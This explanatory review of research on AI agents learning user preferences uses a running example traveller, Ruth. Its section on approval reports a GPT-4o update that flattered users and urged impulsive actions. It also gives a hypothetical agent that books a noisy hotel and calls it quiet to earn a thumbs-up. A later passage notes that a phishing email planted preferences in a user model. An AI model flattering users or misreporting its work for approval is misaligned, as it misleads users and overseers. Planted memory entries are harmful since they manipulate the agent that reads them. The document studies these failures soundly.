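Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and objects. If the objection cuts the probability of the comma after "YES" from 50% to 5%, A is log 0.1, or −2.3, and the model learns to stop sooner. If the next message is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities should be nearly equal and the model learns little, so nobody has to decide whether Ruth's question about Monday was a complaint.

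After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved by about 1 to 3 percentage points on five tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on one test of general helpfulness but lost 1 point on hard technical questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that the method can adapt a model to one person, but they tested this only with simulated users.

Developers can also use reactions to train the reward models that score answers. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on reactions match or beat conventional ones, including some with many times more parameters. Reactions collected from many people therefore seem to contain a usable signal, even though a single message from Ruth is hard to interpret.

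### Guessing a mood from an event

*Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JARVIS-Bench, which tests whether models can infer people's moods from their ordinary lives rather than from their responses to an agent in chat. The benchmark is built from several weeks of daily logs in which participants recorded events such as meals, exercise and shopping, and added keywords for their mood.

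The mood task uses 123 events from 15 people. A model reads about the person's earlier days and the earlier events of the same day, then gets the event itself, either as a factual description without the mood keywords or as a photograph. It must classify the mood as positive, negative or mixed, and predict the keywords.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families. With all the events pooled, GPT-5 was best at choosing between positive, negative and mixed from text, with 69.9% correct. But 78 of the events were positive, 22 negative and 23 mixed, so always answering "positive" would score 63.4%. Three of the ten models scored lower than that on text, and two matched it. GPT-5 got 86 events right, only eight more than the constant answer, and its score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Most of the models barely beat a constant guess, if at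 all, although Zhang and colleagues call this part of the task partly saturated.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many of the 22 negative events a model recognised. An agent that always assumed Ruth was in a good mood would be right most days but would never detect a bad mood.

Predicting the keywords was harder. The best pooled F1 was 41.1% from photographs, by Qwen3.6-27B, and 39.1% from text. But the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 33% on the three-way choice when given a photograph, compared with 57% when given text.

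The researchers tried newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on the benchmark's preference questions but not on moods, so current models may infer moods better than these scores suggest. They also didn't ask other people to guess the participants' moods, so it is unclear how much anyone could infer from such records.

### When approval becomes the goal

Satisfaction is hard to infer, so developers may prefer to give users a thumbs-up button. A thumbs-up is explicit and easy to count, but it records approval at the moment of the click, which can differ from how well the agent has served the user. Suppose Ruth wants a quiet hotel and none has a free room. Her agent can tell her so, or book a noisy hotel and call it quiet. If 40% of users would give a thumbs-up to the honest reply and 80% to the booking, training for approval will favour the booking.

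In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

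The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the several signals OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed to the problem.

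OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but such trials also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were partly prone to the same error as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on the 27th and began restoring the earlier version on the 28th.

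OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. Under these measures, other evidence can overrule users' approval. But they depend on the company noticing a problem across many users, and an agent that keeps adapting to Ruth could drift in ways that no test before release would catch.

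In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a safeguard for agents that learn continually. Small models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model, the judge, had rated successful based on the user's reaction. The first version of the judge treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. The second version still counted it as success when users politely gave up, and three of the five shopping agents that learned from it collapsed after the first night's training.

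The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. For two weeks, four of five agents using this version performed close to the level of agents trained on the true outcomes. They then declined, and by day 60 they did no better than agents that had judged their own work. The lessons were still accurate, but there were too few of them.

The safeguard also failed when users couldn't see what the agent had done. In simulated customer service, customers saw the conversation but not the company's records, so they often thanked an agent that hadn't completed the task. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures. Ruth is in the same position when she thanks her agent for finding a quiet hotel, because she won't know whether it is quiet until she sleeps there.

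## Learning a preference from repeated choices

An agent can learn more about Ruth's tastes from what she books over several trips than from her reaction to one hotel. A single booking usually fits many explanations, as her $900 flight did. Each new booking makes some of them less likely, so the agent has to keep track of which ones remain plausible.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models learn preferences from repeated choices without most of the difficulties of real behaviour. Their simulated users have fixed preferences and always choose the option they like best, and the model sees every option they turn down. A program can therefore calculate exactly what the choices so far reveal, and the researchers judge the models against that result.

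Qiu and colleagues adapted the task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) by Lin, Fried, Klein and Dragan, in which users ask for flights in words. Someone who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" is picking one flight, but may also be revealing a general preference for JetBlue. Lin and colleagues modelled how a person's preferences would lead them to choose those words. Their model predicted good choices among new flights better than a method that first identified the requested flight and then inferred preferences from that flight alone. Qiu and colleagues removed the language, so the only evidence is users' choices.

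### The flight task

In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights to the user, who then reveals which they prefer. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. After each round, the researchers also test the model on 100 new sets of three flights, without giving it feedback. Random guesses would match the user's choice 33% of the time.

Each feature x has a value from 0 (the earliest, shortest or cheapest, or no stops) to 1. The user has a weight w for each feature, and a flight's utility, or value to that user, is the weighted sum:

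U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A user with a weight of −1 for price strongly prefers cheap flights, and one with 0.5 mildly prefers expensive ones. Four weights with five possible values each make 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues excluded the user with no preferences, whose weights are all 0, leaving 624 simulated users.

The standard is a program called the Bayesian assistant. It starts by giving all 624 sets of weights the same probability, then applies Bayes' rule after each choice:

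P(w | choice) ∝ P(choice | w) × P(w)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Because these users never make mistakes, the likelihood P(choice | w) is 1 if the weights w make the chosen flight the best of the three, and 0 otherwise. Each choice therefore eliminates every set of weights that would have led to a different flight.

To make a recommendation, the assistant calculates each flight's expected utility, which is its average utility over the remaining candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

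EU(flight) = Σ P(w) × U(flight, w)

Suppose Ruth's agent considers only three candidates, and the flights differ only in duration and price. A hurried traveller has weights of −1 for duration and 0 for price, a thrifty traveller has 0 and −1, and a balanced traveller has −1 for both. Ruth is balanced, but the agent doesn't know this. The table gives two invented rounds.

| Round | Flight | Duration | Price | Utility if hurried | Utility if thrifty | Utility if balanced | Expected utility |
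|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.67 |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.47 |
| 1 | C | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −0.73 |
| 2 | D | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | ruled out | −0.9 | −0.50 |
| 2 | E | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 | ruled out | −0.7 | −0.55 |
| 2 | F | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | ruled out | −1.0 | −0.95 |

In round 1, each candidate has a probability of one third. Flight B has the highest expected utility, so the agent recommends it, and Ruth chooses it. A thrifty traveller would have chosen A, so the agent drops that candidate and gives the other two 50% each. In round 2, D has a slightly higher expected utility than E, so the agent recommends D, but Ruth chooses E. The recommendation was wrong but reasonable given what the agent knew. Only the balanced traveller now fits both choices.

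The flight with the highest expected utility isn't always the one the user is most likely to choose. If the agent had assigned a 55% probability to Ruth being the balanced traveller in round 2, it would still have recommended D, although she would more probably have chosen E. So although the Bayesian assistant is a demanding standard for matching users' choices, it may not achieve the highest possible score.

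### How models and people did

The table shows how often several assistants matched the user's choice on the new sets of flights. The two trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, come from an experiment described below.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, off the shelf | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
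| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Gemma did not improve in the four rounds after the first. Llama 3 70B improved the most of the eight off-the-shelf models in the study, but after five rounds it had only reached the level that the Bayesian assistant reached after one.

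The task is also hard for people. Qiu and colleagues recruited 720 participants to make recommendations to 48 of the simulated users. The participants improved more than most of the models did, but they often relied on simple rules. For example, 60% of participants recommended the cheapest flight to a user who cared mainly about leaving early and not at all about price. That user chose a 6 a.m. flight instead.

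Off-the-shelf models seem to behave similarly. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, write that models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights. Equal numbers of simulated users preferred expensive and cheap flights, though the model's guess may be sensible for real travellers. Gemma was less accurate for users whose tastes were further from its initial expectations. In one example, it still gave high probabilities to preferences that the user's choices had contradicted.

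### Better prompts made little difference

Qiu and colleagues tried to improve Gemma's recommendations without training it. Asking it to reason step by step raised its final accuracy from 37% to 39%. Replacing the flight descriptions with numbers lowered accuracy to 36%, so their wording was probably not the problem. With 30 rounds instead of five, accuracy was still 37%.

Gemma chose poorly partly because it didn't use what it had inferred. The researchers asked it to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, and had a separate program choose flights based on the ratings. The program chose correctly 48% of the time, 11 percentage points more than Gemma did.

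Gemma was also given a written description of the Bayesian assistant's estimate of the user's preferences. Gemma's own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the program chose flights from Gemma's ratings. This is close to the test suggested earlier for Ruth's agent, which would receive an accurate description of what she wants from a hotel. Gemma did poorly even with the description, so better inference alone would have done little for its recommendations. A different description might have worked better, and larger models may not share this weakness.

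### Training on guesses

Fine-tuning helped much more. Qiu and colleagues generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 users and made two versions of this training set, with the same flights and user choices but different recommendations from the assistant. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it made the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds.

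Training on the second version, called Bayesian teaching, raised Gemma's final accuracy to 76%, compared with 61% for training on right answers. Two other small models showed the same pattern, with 75% against 62% for Llama 3 8B and 68% against 53% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The test flights differed from the training flights, but the 624 sets of preferences were the same.

Round 2 of Ruth's example helps to explain why wrong recommendations can teach a model more than right ones. At that point, a hurried user and a balanced user have identical histories. In the right-answer data, the assistant still recommends D to the hurried user and E to the balanced one, so the model is trained to give answers it cannot work out from the conversation. In the Bayesian data, the assistant recommends D to both because it uses only the evidence so far, and the model can learn a rule for getting from that evidence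 to the recommendation.

In principle, training on right answers could teach the same skill. *Everything Is Prediction* describes next-token training as a way of learning approximate Bayesian prediction. Given enough conversations like Ruth's, a model would do best by giving D and E the probabilities with which users choose them. But the task has 3,993 possible flights, so the same history hardly ever comes up twice, and each right answer is a single noisy example, whereas the Bayesian assistant has already averaged over the possible users. A shortage of data may not be the whole explanation, though, because Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they trained on more examples.

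They also tested two other explanations. One was that errors in the training data stop a model from memorising answers, in which case random errors should help too. They had the right-answer assistant recommend a random wrong flight 40% of the time, roughly the Bayesian assistant's error rate, and the resulting model reached only 45%.

The Bayesian assistant may also have had an unfair advantage because it started with the correct assumption that all 624 users were equally common. The researchers therefore gave it a prior opposite to Gemma's. If Gemma's prior was that users like cheap flights, the assistant's was that they like expensive ones. Training Gemma on this assistant's guesses still brought it to 66% accuracy, above the 61% it reached when trained on correct answers.

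Bayesian teaching also made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals. If two flights differ only in price, the user's choice is direct evidence of their preference on price, whereas a choice between flights that differ in every way could have many explanations. The accuracy of off-the-shelf Gemma did not depend on how informative the choices were. Both kinds of training made its accuracy depend on this, and Bayesian teaching had the larger effect.

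### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

A short program can do the flight calculation exactly, so a language model that approximates it is mainly useful if the skill carries over to tasks where nobody can write such a program. Qiu and colleagues took the models trained only on flights and tested them on hotels and online shopping. The hotels varied in price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. The shopping task used real products from a shopping website, and each simulated user wanted a product with particular attributes, such as a machine-washable shirt or a gluten-free food. The table gives Gemma's accuracy after five rounds.

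| Task | Off the shelf | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian assistant) |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping data) |

The shopping task has no exact Bayesian assistant because the possible preferences are too numerous and too hard to specify. Training Gemma on flights closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the off-the-shelf model and a version trained on shopping. This matters for developers who have no shopping data.

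Real travellers were harder to predict than the simulated users. Five hundred people rated their own preferences and then chose from five sets of three flights. Only 60% of their choices matched their stated preferences. Off-the-shelf models did well from the start, because most people wanted cheap flights, but they did not improve over the rounds. Models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, and they consistently beat those trained on right answers. They also beat the Bayesian assistant.

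The Bayesian assistant did badly with real people because it makes no allowance for mistakes. If Ruth misread a price in round 1 and booked flight A, the assistant would assign a 100% probability to her being thrifty, and her booking E in round 2 would then rule out the only remaining candidate. An assistant that allowed for a 10% chance of error, split evenly between the other two flights, would give the thrifty traveller a probability of 90% after round 1, and the thrifty and balanced travellers about 49% each after round 2. A few more choices could then correct the mistake.

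Ignoring users' mistakes makes the Bayesian assistant much less accurate. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the simulated users' choices with random ones. The assistant's final accuracy fell from 81% to 68% with one random choice, and to 42% with three. Qiu and colleagues found that when between 10% and 60% of users' choices were mistakes, the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses was more accurate than the assistant itself.

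### Looking inside the trained models

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the same trained versions of Gemma to see whether they represented anything like the Bayesian assistant's probabilities or only imitated its recommendations. They first measured how often each model made the same recommendation as the assistant, whether or not the user agreed with it. The model trained on Bayesian guesses did so 84% of the time, and the one trained on right answers 69%. When the first model disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The other model followed the assistant's ranking less closely when it disagreed, giving 48% and 26%.

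The researchers then used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to a model's internal activations, to check whether those activations contained the probability that the Bayesian assistant gave to each possible weight. Probes could estimate these probabilities from the middle layers of both trained models, roughly layers 15 to 25 of 42. Before the final choice, the average error was 0.25 for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 for the other. Treating all weights as equally likely would give an error of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes of off-the-shelf Gemma did about as badly.

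A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations. For example, they took the 500 conversations in which the Bayesian assistant was most confident that the user liked long flights, and averaged Gemma's activations across them. They then blended this average into Gemma's activations in a new conversation. If Gemma's recommendations depend on this information, they should change when the Bayesian assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same.

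A model that ignored the alteration would score 50% on this test. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, and the model trained on right answers scored 52%. Blending in random activations of the same size had almost no effect, so the change in recommendations came from the content of the activations.

This shows that the probabilities play only a partial causal role in the recommendation. The researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 tokens at once to change the recommendation, and altering a single token in a single layer had no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still read the probabilities, but altering them no longer changed the recommendation. The effect was strongest in Gemma, weaker in Llama 3 8B and close to chance in Qwen 2.5 7B, although Bayesian teaching had improved the recommendations of all three. The researchers chose the layers and tokens to suit the Gemma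 model trained on Bayesian guesses, which may have put the other Gemma model at a disadvantage.

Gemma had learned more about users from training on right answers than its recommendations showed. When the researchers used a separate program to calculate expected utilities from the probabilities found by the probes, agreement with the Bayesian assistant rose from 69% to 78%. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the same procedure raised agreement only from 84% to 86%, so this model was already using nearly everything the probes could find.

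The trained model also seems to reach its estimate differently from the Bayesian assistant, which updates a running tally after each round. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the model's connections between parts of the conversation. Its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 84% to 56% when it had to pass information from one round to the next, but only to 68% when it could gather all the evidence at the end. Neither restriction matches what the model normally does, but gathering the evidence at the end appears closer. A developer could therefore read an estimate of Ruth's tastes from one point in such a model, but couldn't correct it by editing that point.

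### Newer models and a division of labour

Qiu and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. Their results leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models, or those that reason at length before answering. Many current agents could also check all 624 candidates by writing and running code. It is therefore unclear how well the assistants of late 2026 would do on the flight task. The task also lasts only five rounds, so it doesn't test what happens when a user's tastes change and older choices become misleading.

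*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between inferring a preference and using it. Models were given up to 50 film ratings by one of four types of simulated user, and had to identify the type and predict how the user would rate another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. The models were again old ones, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

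*Trip+* (2026) tested newer models on travel planning over several turns of conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at producing feasible plans that met users' explicit requirements, but it did less well on their softer preferences. GPT-5.4 scored highest in the part of the benchmark with simulated users, at only 0.52. This task is broader than learning from repeated choices, so a low score could have other causes, such as losing track of an earlier request.

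One response is to divide the work between a language model and a conventional program. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model how a new user would probably trade one feature against another, such as how much they would pay to save an hour of travel. A program converts the answers into a prior over the user's weights and updates it with Bayes' rule after each choice. Unlike Qiu and colleagues' assistant, the program allows for noisy choices, so one odd booking can't rule out the user's true weights.

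The combined system was tested on seven datasets of choices by real people, mainly using Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode switched off. It was up to 18 percentage points more accurate than showing the same model a person's past choices and having it predict the next one directly, and it was never significantly less accurate.

The language model helped most before the first choice. On records of real trips in London, the system predicted how people would travel with 62% accuracy, compared with 22% for a program that started with no assumptions about their tastes. A statistical model fitted to the choices of about 1,200 other travellers reached 78%. After one observed choice, the program without assumptions was as accurate as the system on the London data. On most of the datasets, the prior was about as useful without information about the individual user, because the language model mainly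 contributed knowledge about people in general.

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model how uncertain it was about each trade-off. On their development dataset, they had to widen its ranges about 16 times before the program could learn from new choices as quickly as it did with a fixed level of uncertainty. An overconfident prior would be a particular problem for someone with unusual tastes, because the program would need many more choices to overcome it. The program also considers only features that someone has listed in advance, so a missing feature causes the same problem as the concert missing from the list of Ruth's goals.

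## Recording a user's preferences and revising them

Nobody could list in advance everything that might matter to Ruth across flights, emails and dinners, so most agents keep a looser record of her tastes than the program Arcanjo and colleagues built. The form of that record affects how much each request costs and whether Ruth could find a mistake in it.

### Histories, sentences and vectors

An agent can keep the raw history of a user's messages, bookings and edits, and reread it for each request. It can write sentences describing the user, perhaps with the evidence or a level of confidence. Or it can learn a vector, a list of numbers that adjusts a model's output to suit the user. Developers can store user information outside the model and retrieve it when needed, which Xu and colleagues call external memory, or build it into the model, which they call internal memory.

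| Form | What it might hold about Ruth | Cost | Can she read it? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | All her bookings and emails | Cheap to store, expensive to reread for every request | Yes, but it is too long to check | The agent misses a pattern or acts on something out of date |
| Sentences | "Usually pays extra for nonstop flights" (confidence 7 out of 10) | Extra model calls to write and revise, then little to read | Yes | A sentence is wrong or too broad |
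| Vector | 0.8, −0.3, 1.1 and so on | Training first, then very little per request | No | The model ignores the vector and treats her as a typical user |

Keeping a user's raw history loses nothing. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions whose right answer depends on a user's long history. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3.5 picked the right option 57% of the time when it could read the whole history and 45% without any history. Five systems that condense or search the history scored between 42% and 49%. The full history didn't help when the model had to write its own answer. The quality score was 0.23 with it and 0.26 without it. Lu and colleagues suspect that multiple-choice options hint at which preference is relevant. Their own system, which writes a few sentences about the user to suit each request, scored 54% on the multiple-choice questions and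 0.33 on written answers.

Storing a user's history as vectors saves the most computation. *ProTTT* (2026) stores the history in small learned modules. This used about 25 times fewer prompt tokens than rereading the history and produced answers about nine times faster. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) converts the history into soft prompts, which are vectors that a model reads in place of words. This method beat rereading the full history once the history reached 128,000 tokens.

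Developers can partly translate a learned memory back into words. Models with *ProTTT* memory wrote user profiles containing 6.9 claims supported by the user's history, compared with 3.9 without it. But correcting a sentence in such a profile wouldn't change the memory that produced it.

### Learning from edits

Edits are a convenient source for written preferences, because people make them anyway and each one pairs what the agent wrote with what the user wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) sets up a task called PRELUDE, in which an agent writes something, the user edits it, and the agent tries to reduce the total amount of editing over many rounds.

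CIPHER first finds the earlier documents most similar to the new one and merges the preferences stored with them into one description. It writes a draft using that description, then looks at what the user changed. If the changes are large, it asks a language model which preference would best explain them and stores the answer with the document. If the changes are very small, it stores the description it used, because asking for an explanation would lead the model to conclude that the user has no preferences when the draft had already met them.

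GPT-4 simulated the user for 200 summaries and 200 emails. The simulated user had different preferences for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a playful story for news, but the agent wasn't told which kind it had. The table gives the number of tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced, and the number the language model processed.

| Method | Summaries: tokens edited | Summaries: tokens processed | Emails: tokens edited | Emails: tokens processed |
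|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,300 | 150,000 | 31,100 | 165,000 |
| One description for all documents, updated each round | 57,900 | 889,000 | 26,900 | 863,000 |
| Five similar past edits copied into the prompt | 38,600 | 800,000 | 32,400 | 1,212,000 |
| CIPHER, using five similar documents | 33,000 | 300,000 | 10,100 | 209,000 |
| True preference supplied | 6,600 | 167,000 | 1,900 | 162,000 |

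Written preferences worked better than raw edits and cost far less. They had to be specific to the kind of document, since using a single description for all summaries was worse than learning nothing. Ruth's agent would make the same mistake if it learned from a note to her Lisbon host that she wants two-sentence emails, then applied that to a letter to her sister.

CIPHER closed 72% of the gap between an agent that learns nothing and one given the true preference on emails, but only 37% on summaries. Seven human judges also compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on raw edits.

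### Testing a hypothesis before storing it

CIPHER stores the first explanation it finds for an edit, and that explanation may be wrong. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) tests the preferences it infers by using them to do the task and comparing the result with the user's version. It revises the preferences to explain the differences and tries again, up to three times. It then splits the preferences into separate components and scores each one against other examples of the user's work.

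Suppose Ruth cuts her agent's three-paragraph draft to two sentences. The agent infers that she writes brief emails without pleasantries, and redrafts the email on that basis. The new draft is about the right length, but it ends with her full name, whereas she signed with an initial. The agent adds this to its hypothesis and then checks all three components against three older emails. A score of +2 means that an email strongly confirms the component, and −2 means that it strongly contradicts it. (The scores are invented.)

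| Component | Email to a hotel | Email to an airline | Email to a colleague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps emails to a few sentences | +2 | +1 | +1 | 1.33 |
| Leaves out pleasantries | −2 | +1 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Signs with an initial | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0.33 |

PREDICT drops any component with an average below 0.25, so the agent would keep the first and last components and drop the one about pleasantries. If it had tested the whole hypothesis at once, it might have discarded the correct inference about length because of the mistake about pleasantries. Averaging also means the agent can keep a preference despite an exception, such as the formal signature on the email to the airline.

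*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a later method, PREDICT, which also repeats the cycle of drafting and comparing until the draft matches the user's or the description stops changing. On writing tasks adapted from PRELUDE, with GPT-4o as the user, it did 41% better than CIPHER. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues changed the tasks because they found the amount of editing was only weakly related to how well an agent had inferred the preferences. Two drafts written from the same preferences could need very different amounts of editing, so CIPHER's results are a rough guide to what it learned.

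### Filling in what a request leaves out

An agent needs stored preferences most when a request is incomplete. If Ruth says "book me a flight", the booking tool may still require a cabin class. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MPT, to test whether agents can supply such details. It has 4,695 test cases based on 459 histories, which average about 15 sessions each.

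The cases come in three types. In recall, the missing value appears several times in the history, so the agent can copy it. In induction, it appears only once, and the agent has to check whether the user's other choices suggest a lasting preference. In transfer, it never appears. For example, a user who has picked cheap restaurants, free attractions and compact cars now needs a flight, and the expected answer is economy class.

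Yoon and colleagues also propose PRefine, a method that keeps one written hypothesis about the user. After each session, a language model writes a new version. A second prompt, the verifier, checks this version against the whole history to see whether it is supported by evidence, general and practical enough to use, and consistent over time. If the hypothesis fails, the verifier outputs the reasons and the model revises it, up to five times.

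The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over five models including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for requests with no other clues to the missing values.

| Method | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 49 | 39 | 18 |
| Retrieved pieces of history | 31 | 30 | 15 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 41 | 37 | 16 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 64 | 56 | 13 |
| PRefine | 78 | 72 | 32 |

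A-MEM's notes helped when the value was somewhere in the history, but on transfer they did worse than rereading the full history. PRefine was the only method to beat the full history on transfer, but its score was still low. When the history contained conflicting choices, PRefine scored 17 for the omitted details on transfer, compared with 12 for the full history.

The verifier accounts for PRefine's advantage. In a comparison on three of the models, using the full history scored 30 on these requests, and using an unchecked hypothesis scored 22. Revising the hypothesis five times without the verifier lowered the score to 13, while revising it with the verifier raised it to 58. A model that revises its own guess without new evidence apparently tends to make it worse. PRefine adds only 26 tokens to each request, while the other memories add between 97 and 1,083.

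Transfer is simpler in MPT than it would be for real people. Yoon and colleagues defined only five preferences, such as low cost and saving energy, and built some of the users by combining separate dialogues that showed the same preference. They therefore assumed that people who economise on one thing also economise on others. Ruth may eat cheaply to afford a nonstop flight, and an agent that had recorded "prefers cheap options" would then book her a cheaper flight with a stop.

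### Recording how sure the agent is

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches a person's screen and writes statements about that person. PRefine either accepts or rejects a hypothesis, but this system gives each statement a confidence from 1 to 10, so an agent can keep a weak guess without relying on it. The system also stores the observations and reasoning behind each statement, and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date.

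In one case, the system observed the paper's first author switching between a draft and an ice cream video and recorded, with a confidence of 6, that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. It later recorded, with the same confidence, that the user had sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. After a search found that the two statements were related, the system replaced them with a broader one, that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, with a confidence of 10. A contradictory observation could instead have lowered the confidence. Statements whose confidence falls to zero stay in the record, but searches leave them out by default.

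In a test where the system read 200 emails from each of 18 people, every statement with a confidence of 10 was correct, although two observations seem like little evidence for certainty. Participants judged 76% of its statements accurate, about the same as for versions that could not retrieve and revise old statements. Retrieval mainly improved the confidence levels. Shaikh and colleagues measured these by the average squared gap between the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the truth (1 for a correct statement, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised statements without searching for related ones scored 0.36. Giving every statement a confidence of 50% would score 0.25.

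However, giving every statement a confidence of 76% would score about 0.18, so the full system's confidence levels were not much better overall than a well-chosen constant. The system was usually too cautious, which is safer than being overconfident for an agent that might act on a guess.

Some errors came from emails that contained little information about the person. One participant found that the system had inferred their interests from a phishing email and given the resulting statements fairly high confidence. A scammer or advertiser could exploit this to plant a preference in someone's record. Participants also marked seven of 180 statements as violating their privacy, although the system screens observations for sensitive material before using them. One participant was surprised to find friends' names in the record.

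### Separating habits from intentions

The record could also include why a person acts. *TRIPLE*, by Noh, Jin and colleagues, keeps two profiles of each user. The habit profile lists recurring patterns in the user's recent actions. The intention profile describes the user's attitudes, what they think others expect of them, and how easy they believe an action to be. A language model updates this profile after each action. The system also writes an explanation of how habit and intention combined in past cases, and uses it to guide the next prediction.

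For example, one researcher usually began paper titles with words like "Exploring" but gave one paper a more formal title. TRIPLE's explanation was that academic expectations had overridden the habit. Nobody asked the researcher whether this was true, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, though it may still help with prediction.

The explanations did help with writing tasks. On predicting news headlines, a score for overlap with the user's own wording rose from 0.168 with the two profiles alone to 0.197 with explanations. Noh and colleagues also argue that the two profiles can conflict and confuse a model that has no explanation to reconcile them. The evidence for this is mixed. Adding the intention profile to the habit profile lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 79% (three answers out of 200) when a model sorted news articles into categories, but raised it from 54.5% to about 65%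 when the task was choosing tags for films.

The habits in TRIPLE are also only regularities in behaviour, so a habit profile would record that Ruth eats crisps most evenings but not whether she wants to stop.

### Storing tastes as numbers

Vectors avoid having to put a preference into words, which suits tastes that people can't easily describe. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) adds one to the reward models that developers train on people's comparisons of answers. A network called the encoder reads one user's comparisons and produces a range of plausible vectors z for that user. A second network, the decoder, scores an answer using both the answer and z. Training maximises this quantity:

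E[log P(choice | answers, z)] − β × KL(q(z | user's choices) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards the networks for predicting the user's choices. In the second, q is the distribution over vectors for this user, p is a prior shared by all users, and KL measures how far q is from p. The number β sets how much that distance counts. When a user has made few choices, q therefore stays close to p. The spread of q shows how uncertain the system is, which it can use to select more informative comparisons, so it needs fewer of them for each new user.

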